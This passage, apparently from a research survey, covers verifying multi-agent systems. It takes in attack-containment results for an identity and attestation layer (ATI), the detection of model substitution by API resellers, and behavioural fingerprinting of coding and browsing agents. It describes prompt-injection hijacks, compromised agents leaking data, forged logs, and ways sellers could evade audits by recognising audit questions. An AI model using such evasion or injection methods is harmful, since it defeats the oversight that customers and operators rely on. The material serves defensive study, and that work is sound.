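The investor's firm may check the research agent, which then checks the data company's agent, but the firm still has no direct evidence about the data company's agent. Forough and colleagues found no hardware platform that supports passing trust along a chain like this, and they call it one of the most basic open problems. Even if the research agent forwarded the data company's report, the firm would need to know which measurements to accept for an agent it had never approved. It would also need evidence that the research agent used the prices that agent sent.

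## How many attacks do identity and attestation checks stop when tested together?

In November 2026, Nguyen and Husain tested identity and configuration checks together, adding them one at a time and counting how many attacks still succeeded. Their system, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), raised the share of failed attacks from 43% to 84%. Nearly all the gain came from attacks involving bad credentials, changed configurations or forbidden database writes. Hijacks through injected text succeeded about as often as before.

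### ATI's five layers

ATI puts a checkpoint outside the agent's model. It has five layers, which its designers call planes:

1. **Identity** confirms that the sender signed the request with the private key behind its identifier, and refuses requests that have no key.
2. **Trust** checks that a partner organisation's authority issued the sender's certificate for one of its own agents, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that nobody has revoked it.
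3. **Attestation** compares the agent's model, its web-search tool and the hash of its system prompt with the approved versions.
4. **Policy** inspects every database read and write. It refuses writes ordered by another organisation, transactions that the system has already processed, and bulk reads from a sensitive office.
5. **Accountability** blocks nothing. It keeps a signed log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain.

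The first three layers act before the model sees a request, and Policy acts each time the agent uses the database. In one recorded run, an agent at one organisation told another organisation's agent to mark a student as graduated. Without ATI, the second agent saved the change. With ATI, the request passed the first three layers because the credentials and software were in order, but Policy blocked the change when the second agent tried to save it.

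### The experiment

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and contact with outsiders. Together the organisations used six agent frameworks, but the attack tests involved only two organisations, one running CrewAI and the other AutoGen.

The researchers wrote each of the 14 attack cases in five ways and ran every version three times on each of five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku). That gives 75 trials per case, although framework errors left three of the baseline runs with 67 to 72 trials. Five judge models read each trial and decided by majority vote whether the attack had failed.

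In the study, *containment* is the share of attacks that fail. It differs from a check's power because an attack also counts as contained if the agent's model refuses to cooperate.

| Attack | No checks | All checks | Layer meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials requests a student's grades | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| An impostor presents a certificate from an unknown authority | 53% | 100% | Trust |
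| A certificate has expired | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| An authority certifies an agent of another organisation | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| A compromised partner sends harmful content | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone replaces the search tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone resubmits a processed transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
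| One organisation orders another to change its records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| An insider requests a bulk export | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| A compromised agent tries to leak another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Hidden instructions in advising notes hijack an agent | 51% | 52% | None |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |
| **All 14 cases** | **43%** | **84%** | |
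| **The 11 cases run under every condition** | **40%** | **80%** | |

For the expired certificate, the wrongly issued certificate and the changed prompt, the researchers ran only the baseline and the step that added the relevant layer. They inferred the other results, including the final 100%. The inference is reasonable because a request that one layer refuses never reaches the next, but the 11 fully tested cases give the cleaner comparison.

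The overall figure of 84% depends heavily on which attacks are on the list. Average containment rose from about 38% to 95% in the ten cases that a layer fully targets, but only from 56% to 58% in the other four. A list with more hijacks would therefore have produced a much lower total, so the 84% can't be used to estimate how many real attacks ATI would stop. The list also omits agents that were already malicious when their own organisation approved them, which would pass the first three layers.

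The two Policy results in the seventies show that a fixed rule can miss attacks it is meant to stop. The rule against outside changes applies only when an agent calls the database's write function. The rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

### Why the replaced model went unnoticed

In the model-replacement case, the researchers secretly ran the student-records agent on GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its approved model. The substitute answered ordinary requests as normal, so neither it nor any other agent had anything suspicious to refuse. Without the attestation layer, the substitution succeeded in all 75 trials.

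The changed prompt contained a harmful instruction, which the agent's model refused 27% of the time. A poisoned search tool returned visibly suspicious content, which the models resisted in 79% of trials even without ATI. A substitution that causes no visible harm gives the models nothing to refuse or resist, so the firm needs a check that doesn't depend on anyone noticing odd behaviour.

Attestation caught every replacement because it compared the running model with the approved one. The comparison is deterministic, so 75 successes provide little more evidence than one would. They show that the check works when it receives correct information about the model, which is the easier part of the problem.

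### Compromised agents and injected instructions

In the compromised-agent case, an attacker told an office agent to abandon its role and extract another office's financial-aid data. Containment rose from 44% to 67%, but no layer targets this attack, and Nguyen and Husain treat the rise as noise. Containment in other untargeted cases also changed by 10 to 25 points, and sometimes fell, as it did for the insider's bulk export (from 96% to 81%).

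Some of these swings are larger than chance would usually produce. With 75 independent trials in each run, a rate near 50% would rarely move by more than about 16 points between runs. Failed model calls may have contributed. In the runs with no checks or only the identity check, three of the five models sometimes returned empty or rate-limited replies, which the judges may have scored as real answers.

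Adding layers barely changed the average result for prompt injection, which stayed between 51% and 53%. Models varied widely: two never resisted the injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. All five models are old as of late 2026 and several are small, so the hijack results are weak evidence about current agents. The certificate and configuration checks depend much less on the model because they run before it does.

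The judges also add some uncertainty. Four of the five were also among the agent models, so a model sometimes graded its own transcript. The judges agreed on 96% of votes and were unanimous in 86% of trials, so one biased vote would rarely have changed a verdict. But models can share a blind spot that agreement among them wouldn't reveal.

### Honest work and time per check

Agents also attempted six harmless tasks 15 times each. They completed 82 of 90 runs without ATI (91%) and 83 of 90 with it (92%), so the checks didn't noticeably interfere with normal work. All of these runs used approved configurations, so they don't show how often ATI would stop an honest agent after a legitimate update that someone forgot to register.

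The log's alarm for combined data raised false alarms because it flags any request that reads private data from two offices, which one of the six harmless tasks had to do. Someone reviewing the log would need another way to distinguish that task from the attack.

All the checks for a request with one database call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or about 0.02% of a one-second model call. The identity and trust checks took 151 of those microseconds, mostly to verify signatures. Attestation took only 0.2 microseconds because it compared values already in the program's memory, and the timing excluded the prompt hash. Hardware attestation is far slower, taking about 0.2 seconds for each input and answer in Omega.

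### What the 100% results leave out

ATI's test system ran all eight organisations in a single process, and the attestation layer trusted whatever configuration it read there. An attacker who controlled the machine could run a different model while the attestation layer reported the approved one.

The check also ran only once, when a request first entered the federation. It didn't examine agents the request reached later, including those in another organisation. A swap after entry would go unnoticed until a new request triggered another check.

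The tool check was even narrower. It identified the approved search tool by the names of its code module and function, so edited code that kept those names would probably pass. Detecting a change like the one in postmark-mcp, the tampered email tool, would require a hash of the code.

In the trust tests, ATI stopped the compromised partner because the other organisation had already revoked it. This shows that agents obey a revocation, but not that they can discover a compromise. The "stolen certificate" case used a certificate from an unrecognised authority, so it didn't test an attacker who had copied a genuine private key. ATI has no way to detect such an attacker.

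Nguyen and Husain also published an installable version of ATI that lets an organisation check another organisation's agent when that agent sends a request. In the tests, each organisation instead checked its own agent before that agent answered. In the installable version, the calling agent's authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and the agent's machine sends a signed report of what it is currently running.

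The attack results come from the test system, not the package. The caller's own machine produces the package's reports, so a compromised machine can still sign a false report. The package is also meant to help whoever receives a request trust the caller, whereas the investor's firm sends the request and has to trust the agent that replies.

### Results from other systems

Other combined checks have perfect or near-perfect scores, but mostly against attacks their designers built them to stop. The closest comparison is in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, which tested a research assistant with a coordinator and four specialist agents. Each agent's certificate names its model and contains a hash covering its tools. Every exchange goes into a signed log, and a verifier can rerun a model on the recorded input to see whether it gives a similar answer.

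This system detected all seven attacks in a live test with Claude models, including a switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Haiku 4.5. Ordinary OAuth logins and standard activity logs detected none of them, though neither is designed to check an agent's model or tools. The system raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.3%.

One of the seven attacks got past the certificate check. The agent declared the right model and tools but returned text the attacker had supplied. Only rerunning the model exposed this. The test required an 85% match between the new answer and the old one, and none of the characters matched.

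An unchanged agent could fail that 85% threshold in regular use. In a separate experiment in the same paper, repeated answers from an unchanged Claude Sonnet 4 matched by only 82.3% on average, so some must have fallen below 85%. The system also didn't block injected instructions that spread from one agent to the next, though investigators could use its log to trace them afterwards.

*AIP*, the identity protocol that names long-lived agents by web domain, checks credentials and delegated permissions but not configurations. It rejected all 600 attacks across six categories. Only its full chain of signed permissions caught the attacks in two categories, excessive delegation and evading the audit record. In a deployment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total response time.

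*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) adds policy rules to signed requests and reports that this stopped every attack in 174 test cases, with no false alarms. In one example, a model hijacked by poisoned data requests a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, but the file tool rejects it because a policy forbids access to any path containing the word "credentials".

*Attestation is All You Need* applies this idea to agents on supercomputers. Its system, AEGIS, derives limits from each agent's task, such as which files it may read and how much data it may send, then monitors what the agent does on the machine. AEGIS detected all four kinds of hijack in its tests and raised no false alarms on the harmless workflows. With the limits alone, its detection rate was 75%, and it reached 100% only after its designers added patterns from known attacks. These rates aren't directly comparable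 with ATI's much weaker result on prompt injection, because the two tests used different attacks and agents.

All these systems also rely on honest components to perform the checks. *SAGA* (2025) presents a system that controls which agents may contact each other, and tests it against eight kinds of hostile agent, assuming that the system's cryptography and user registration hold. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) carried out 16 attacks on the same system from inside its management, access-control and database components. Four of them allowed forbidden contact between agents, and five blocked contact that should have been allowed.

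ATI depends on similar trust, because an attacker with an organisation's log-signing key could write a false history that passes verification. Even without the key, someone could delete the newest entries unnoticed, because nothing records how long the log should be.

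## Can a change of model be detected from an agent's text?

Without attestation, the investor's firm can only infer the research agent's model from its output. A single briefing will rarely reveal a change, and no agent noticed the replaced model in the ATI experiment. But each model has characteristic wording, and over many answers this can form a repeatable pattern, or fingerprint, that points to a particular model.

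Most research on such fingerprints concerns companies that sell access to models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt from a customer's program and returns text. Each address that serves a model this way is an *endpoint*. A seller can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it charges for. If the research company buys its model from such a seller, it could deliver briefings from the wrong model without knowing it.

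### Why one answer isn't enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model is describing a share price and gives "rose" a probability of 60%, "fell" 30% and "held" 10%. The genuine model will write "held" one time in ten, and a different model may well write "rose", so neither word is enough to tell which model wrote it.

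Honest sellers also change these probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If the figures above are for a temperature of 1, at 0.5 the same three words have chances of about 78%, 20% and 2%. Sellers may also exclude unlikely tokens, apply penalties that discourage repetition, or add a system prompt that the customer never sees. Some save memory by storing the model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantisation. Sellers rarely document these choices.

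Even the serving software can affect a model's accuracy. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware with six serving programs, always choosing the most likely token. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a mathematics test with the best program and 61.9% with the worst. A customer who saw only those two scores could easily have suspected that the model had been swapped for a cheaper one.

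### Comparing samples and asking chosen questions

One way to handle the randomness is to collect many answers and compare their distribution with the genuine model's. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model. They then pair answers to the same prompt and count the positions where the characters match. If pairs from the same source match more than pairs from different sources, the two sources probably differ. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, they shuffle the answers between the two samples and repeat the calculation many times.

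With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against small changes such as quantisation. It almost always detected a completely different model, although power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. These differences don't prove that the sellers had swapped the model, because quantisation and incorrectly applied settings can also cause them. The test also depends on both sides using the same sampling settings, which a customer often can't confirm.

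In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) choose the questions more carefully, looking for ones that distinguish between models but that each model answers similarly under different settings and system prompts. Asking a model about the size of its training set works well even though models usually make up the answer, because each makes it up in its own way. Using eight questions, LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

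Asking for the model's name is unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues list several open models that claimed to be ChatGPT. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model claimed to be ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a system prompt could make every substitute model claim to be the advertised one.

A dishonest seller can also learn to recognise fixed audit questions. Tian trained a simple classifier that identified 98% of audit questions of several common kinds, while mistaking only 1% of real user requests for them. A seller could use such a classifier to send audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

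*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well existing methods hold up against this kind of evasion. Text classifiers can distinguish different models with about 98% accuracy, but they distinguished a model from its quantised version with only 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, which is about chance. When the seller used a quantised version for 20% of its answers, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

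Benchmark scores also couldn't establish whether a seller had swapped the model, because a seller that hides its temperature setting can blame a poor score on it. Checking for identical answers didn't work either. Over 100 prompts, with the software always choosing the most likely token, no answer from the commercial services exactly matched one from a local copy of the model. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from the probabilities that some endpoints return with each token, but a seller can stop returning them. They considered trusted hardware the most robust solution.

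### An audit of unofficial sellers

These methods have also produced evidence from a real market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often at a discount or in countries where the official service isn't available. The researchers found 17 of these services by searching the code behind academic papers, and traced their use to 187 papers.

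They then tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 (45.8%) to a model other than the advertised one. Three more matched the right model but differed from the official version by an unusual amount. Model Equality Testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

The error rates were estimated on six endpoints built for the purpose, three honest and three serving a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At those rates, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false mismatch, so eleven mismatches are strong evidence that something was wrong in this group.

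The cause of the mismatches is less certain. At two of the services, LLMmap matched the supposed GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the supposed GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 points below the official one on competition mathematics. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse, so LLMmap probably detected a real difference but misidentified the model. In two other mismatches, LLMmap identified a larger model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A seller has little reason to make that swap, so these may be errors.

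A correct match could also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% at the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A firm that had approved the research agent with full reasoning would want to know about that change.

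The three services were popular ones in a market with little oversight, so the 45.8% doesn't indicate how often ordinary companies substitute models.

### How API-TAIL scores an answer

*API-TAIL* (Mei et al., October 2026) addresses a case that Model Equality Testing failed to detect, in which a seller swaps the model for only a fraction of requests. Its test relies on the fact that honest settings, such as a changed temperature or a hidden system prompt, affect all the answers in a batch, while partial substitution makes only a few of them odd.

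The auditor measures oddness by running a copy of the advertised model on each returned answer and recording the probability it assigns to each token. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. In the share-price example, surprisal is 0.51 for "rose", 1.20 for "fell" and 2.30 for "held".

A poem usually contains more surprising words than a legal notice, so the auditor also needs to know how much surprise to expect. The *expected surprisal* at a position is the average surprisal of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.90, so the surprisal of "held" is 1.40 above the expected value and that of "rose" is 0.39 below it. The variance, which measures how much surprisal normally varies at that position, is 0.32.

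The score for a whole answer adds up the excess surprisal over all its tokens and divides by the square root of the summed variance:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

In this formula, s is the surprisal of the token that appeared, H is the expected surprisal at that position and σ² is the variance. If the advertised model wrote the answer at the assumed temperature, z is usually close to zero and exceeds 3 only about once in 740 answers. Longer answers can reveal smaller differences. An answer with 100 positions like the one above would need a total excess surprisal of about 17, or 0.17 per token, to score above 3. With 400 such positions, 0.08 per token would be enough.

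**Temperature alignment.** The auditor doesn't know the seller's real temperature, and a wrong guess would make every genuine answer look odd. API-TAIL tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This also partly corrects for penalties and hidden prompts. A few substituted answers shift the chosen temperature only slightly, so they still stand out.

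The test then counts the answers that score above 3. Some honest configurations produce several of these even after alignment, so the auditor needs a threshold for how many to tolerate. Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, levels of precision and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they simulated many honest audits and recorded the count that only 5% of them exceeded. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold.

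For 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8. If a substitute wrote 10% of the batch, or about 20 answers, between a quarter and a half of those would have to score above 3 to raise an alarm.

### Results on real endpoints

The researchers tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, at 26 endpoints they classed as honest. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and long answers of up to 400 tokens with each seller's default settings. To simulate a dishonest seller, they mixed answers from a real substitute endpoint with answers from their own copy of the advertised model.

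The table shows the results for 200 requests when the main substitute wrote 10% of the answers. Qwen's main substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by an outside provider. Gemma's was a cheaper model from the same family.

| Advertised model and answer length | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% |
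| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length. An unrelated DeepSeek model was the easiest substitute to detect, with 100% power in all four settings.

The previous Qwen release was the hardest to detect. When the researchers took its long answers from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL had a power of 0% at 10% substitution. Doubling the batch to 400 answers didn't help, and even at 25% substitution power reached only 7%. With the same release from the outside provider, power was 69%. With short answers and fixed settings, the two versions had similar results (42% and 33%), so the developer's default settings probably caused the difference. Even an auditor who knows which model a seller might substitute therefore can't predict the test's power without knowing how the seller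 would run it.

The maximum of 6.9% also depends on which endpoints count as honest. Mei and colleagues excluded ten others that used very low precision, ignored the requested temperature or openly added their own system prompt. One endpoint that added a prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Five of the six Gemma endpoints in this group each failed 13% to 53% of audits with long answers. A customer might want to know about such changes, but an alarm wouldn't distinguish them from a swapped model.

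The list of legitimate configurations matters for the same reason. Without repetition penalties in the list, the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 26.9% of the audits with short answers. The alignment step was just as important, since power fell to zero in three of the four settings when the temperature was fixed at 1.

Two older tests, Model Equality Testing and the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had no power to detect 10% substitution when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The latter ranks each answer among many from a local copy of the model. Both tests had to be adapted for the API-TAIL experiments, which could have weakened them, and Model Equality Testing had only two answers per prompt from each side. But in a separate check on Qwen with the usual ten answers, Model Equality Testing still detected nothing, even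 at 25% substitution.

The experiments didn't include a seller that replaces the model on every request. The whole batch would then shift, and the alignment step might remove some of the difference it is supposed to preserve.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 endpoints, and 100 of them (1%) substitute another model for some requests. The other 9,900 are honest.

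With the figures for Gemma's long answers (100% power and a 6.9% false-alarm rate), the test flags all 100 dishonest endpoints and about 683 honest ones, so only 13% of the alarms are correct. With the figures for Qwen's long answers (69% and 0.2%), it flags 69 dishonest endpoints and about 20 honest ones, so about 78% of the alarms are correct. An auditor who plans to accuse a seller would be better off with the less powerful test, although it misses 31 of the dishonest sellers.

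Both calculations assume that every honest endpoint has the same false-alarm rate as the worst one in its setting, but most had much lower rates. Across the nine honest Gemma endpoints, the average rate for long answers was about 0.9%, which would make roughly 53% of alarms correct. For Qwen, using the average rate would make over 90% of alarms correct.

The share of dishonest sellers matters just as much. If half of all endpoints substituted models, about 94% of alarms would be correct even at the 6.9% rate. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence against an unofficial reseller than against an established company.

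A second audit would remove many false alarms that arise by chance, but an honest seller with an unusual system prompt would probably fail again.

### What the test needs

An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. But the auditor must have the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT or Claude for anyone except their developers. Partial information from an API is a poor substitute for the weights. Scoring Qwen's long answers using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position reduced the test's power from 69% to 8%.

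Other recent tests work without the weights, provided the auditor can query a trusted endpoint for the same model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often each option comes up. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. However, a small change of settings was enough to make some models fail the audit.

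*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) instead uses requests for random numbers, because models pick some numbers more often than others. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that a trial run had shown to be distinguishable. Both tests use unusual questions that a dishonest seller might recognise.

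The investor's firm also lacks information it would need to use API-TAIL on an agent. API-TAIL calculates how likely an answer is after a particular prompt, but the research agent's prompt includes system instructions and web pages that the firm can't see. The agent may also call its model many times and combine the results, or quote text that the model didn't write. The scores could be badly wrong as a result, since one added system prompt was enough to make an endpoint fail 99% of audits.

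The test also needs many answers. Mei and colleagues tested batches no smaller than 100, and at that size the power for Qwen's short answers was 19%. A firm that orders one briefing a day would need more than three months to collect 100, and would have acted on most of them by then. The firm could use the test to expose a supplier that regularly substitutes models, but not to decide whether to trust a single briefing.

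A swap partway through a conversation is even harder to detect, because the new model imitates the style of the earlier replies. Tian had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the first four replies of a conversation and a cheaper model write the rest. A text classifier's power to detect the substitute fell from 97% to 72% for DeepSeek and from 87% to 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku. Long conversations also changed how honest models answered standard audit questions, so tests calibrated on new conversations often wrongly flagged those models.

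Tian avoids both problems by sending the same conversation to the official model several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out from the official ones. After four replies, this test had a power of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The 16 official requests cost about 45 cents for Sonnet. After one reply, the power was 25%, the maximum possible with four official answers per reply at a 5% false-alarm rate.

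A short task may produce only one reply, but an agent often takes many actions before it answers. A system called LIDAR identifies the model from those actions.

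## Can a change of model be detected from an agent's actions?

LIDAR gives a coding agent a few small programming tasks and records which files it reads, when it edits them, whether it runs the tests and what it does after a failure. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used these records to identify 24 models in three harnesses. The method works well when the tester has samples of every model that could be answering, but less well when the substitute is one the tester has never recorded.

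### How a harness changes the evidence

A text fingerprint works best when the tester can question the model directly. In an agent, the harness adds its own instructions and earlier tool results to each prompt, and the session log mixes the model's text with tool output. Wang and colleagues ran LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to chosen questions, through the three harnesses. It identified the model correctly in only 45% to 57% of cases, compared with over 95% in its original tests. Those tests used different models, so the harness may not explain the whole drop.

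But a harness also leaves some decisions to the model, and different models make them differently. In one example, three models had to repair a function that mishandled strings made only of spaces. DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the program used the function, explained its steps as it went, and ran the tests. Someone who saw only the repaired code would miss these differences.

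The harness influences these actions too. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how often ten older coding agents used various short sequences of actions, on a scale from 0 for two agents with identical habits to 1 for two that share none. Claude 3.5 in two different harnesses scored 0.533, about the same as different generations of one model family (0.518). One of those harnesses follows a fixed routine of 13 steps, so two flexible harnesses might differ less. Still, a tester who ignored the harness could easily mistake a new harness for a new model.

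In Oderinwale's study, a smaller model trained on records of Claude 3.7's work scored only 0.250 against Claude 3.7. A cheaper substitute trained on the advertised model's work may therefore be especially hard to detect from its actions.

### How LIDAR takes a fingerprint

LIDAR uses three pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair ask for the same repair, but one version changes a single condition.

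| What the pair tests | Normal version | Changed version | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking its own work | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests | Whether the agent checks the code after its last edit, and how |
| Recovering from a failure | The tests run normally | The first test run stops with a temporary error | Whether the agent retries at once, looks for the cause or changes the code |
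| Resolving a conflict | The tests agree with the user's instructions | One test contradicts the instructions | Whether the agent follows the user or tries to satisfy the test |

The agent does each version once, in a fresh session, and the six runs together make one fingerprint. LIDAR keeps the results of both versions rather than only the difference between them, because an agent that always checks its work and an agent that never does would both show a difference of zero.

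LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 numbers, called features. Of these, 144 describe decisions in a particular version, such as whether the agent tested its code before or after the final edit. They also cover what the agent said about its work and whether the record supports it. The other 128 summarise habits across all six runs, as averages and as measures of how much the agent's behaviour varied. The features exclude model names, provider names and response times.

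Harnesses record events differently. One may have a special tool for reading files, while in another the agent has to type a command. LIDAR translates both into the same basic actions, so the features mean the same thing in every harness. But a model may still behave differently in each harness, so the tester collects separate reference samples for every combination of model and harness. Wang and colleagues took 15 reference fingerprints per combination, which required 90 runs. Using nine was almost as accurate, averaging 94.0% across harnesses compared with 95.1% for fifteen.

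To identify a new fingerprint, LIDAR gives each candidate model a score:

score = log[(1/n) Σ exp(−d² / 2t)]

Here n is the number of reference fingerprints for that model, and d is the distance from the new fingerprint to one of them. A reference at distance zero adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The constant t, set to 4, controls how quickly a reference's contribution falls with distance. The distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model, and it accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together. Before scoring, LIDAR moves each reference three quarters of the way towards the model's average, so one unusual run has less effect.

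The highest-scoring model may still be a poor match, so a second classifier decides whether the match is close enough to accept. If it accepts a match with the advertised model, the evidence *supports* the provider's claim. If it accepts a match with a different model, the evidence *contradicts* the claim. If it rejects the match, the verdict is *unknown*.

### Results with known and unknown models

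Wang and colleagues first tested LIDAR with all 24 models registered, meaning it had reference samples for each. They then registered only 16, used four others to tune the second classifier, and kept the last four for the final test. The table shows both results and those of Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of text and was the most accurate of the three older methods in every harness.

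| Harness | LIDAR correct, all models registered | Model Equality Testing correct, all models registered | Registered models correctly accepted by LIDAR | Unregistered models wrongly accepted by LIDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The researchers chose LIDAR's features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands. For mini-swe-agent they collected new reference samples but changed nothing else, so the 96.3% result is good evidence that the method itself works in other coding harnesses.

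The two right-hand columns are closer to real use, where a provider might switch to a model released last week or to a private one that no tester has sampled. When every model is registered, the true model is always among the 24 options, and LIDAR only has to pick the best match. When the true model isn't registered, LIDAR has to detect that none of its references fits, which is harder because genuine models also vary from run to run.

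The errors mainly affect honest providers. Between 24% and 29% of fingerprints from registered models ended in an "unknown" verdict or a match with the wrong model. A firm that treated both as alarms would have a false-alarm rate of about a quarter, which is far too high if substitutions are rare. If it ignored the "unknown" verdicts, most unregistered substitutes would go undetected, because "unknown" is the correct verdict for them. A stricter threshold cut wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR then correctly accepted only 58.8% of registered fingerprints.

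Some wrong acceptances do more harm than others. If an unregistered substitute resembles a model other than the advertised one, the verdict still contradicts the provider's claim, and the firm learns that something is wrong. The substitute goes undetected only if it resembles the advertised model, which may be most likely when the provider swaps in a closely related model, such as an older release.

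The final test also included only four unregistered models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families. LIDAR already had references for two other models from each family, so the results don't show how it would perform on a model from a developer for which it has no references.

In a smaller test with six models, LIDAR lost little or no accuracy when the provider disguised the model's identity or changed how its final answers were presented. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested it against a model that deliberately imitates another, or on an agent that uses different models for different steps. The second gap matters because partial substitution is also the hardest case for text tests.

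LIDAR suits a company that runs its own harness and buys access to a model. The research company could use it to check its model supplier, but would need new tasks that fit a research agent. The investor's firm couldn't use it on the research agent, because the firm doesn't control the agent's harness and A2A doesn't reveal the agent's tool calls.

### What a website can learn from a visiting agent

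An agent that browses the web also leaves a record with the sites it visits. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, placed a small tracking program on web pages to record clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. They had 14 models answer questions from Wikipedia and find products on Amazon, all in the same browser harness, and trained a classifier to tell the models apart.

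They measured success with the F1 score, which falls if the classifier misses a model's sessions or attributes other models' sessions to it. The study's headline figure, 96%, is for Seed-2.0-Lite, the model that was easiest to identify, on one set of questions. The average over all 14 models, known as macro F1, was 73% to 79% depending on the tasks. Guessing would give about 7%. The classifier also needed fairly long sessions. Its average score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

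These fingerprints depended heavily on the harness. For six of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment in a second harness, which supplied the text of each page as well as a screenshot. The classifier scored 80% to 83% when they trained and tested it in the same harness, but only 10% to 21%, about the same as guessing, when they trained it in one and tested it in the other. Training it on both raised the score to between 74% and 81%. A website can therefore identify models in several harnesses, but only after it has collected examples from each.

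The fingerprints also carried over poorly to new tasks and sites. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 41% to 50% on the other set, and one trained on Wikipedia scored 30% on Amazon. Unregistered models were also hard to detect. Given one session from a known model and one from an unknown model, the classifier in most tests picked out the unknown one more than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did worse than guessing on three of the four task sets when the unknown model was Seed-2.0-Lite, the model it identified best when registered.

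How a model handles errors can also identify it. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reached 96.0% accuracy on six older models from how each repaired failed tool calls in a fixed harness.

### Identifying the agent product instead of the model

A website's operator might care more about which company's agent is visiting than about which model it runs on. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 visits from each of six agent products and frameworks: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the browsing agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The first three ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so the paper's classifier must have told them apart by something other than the model.

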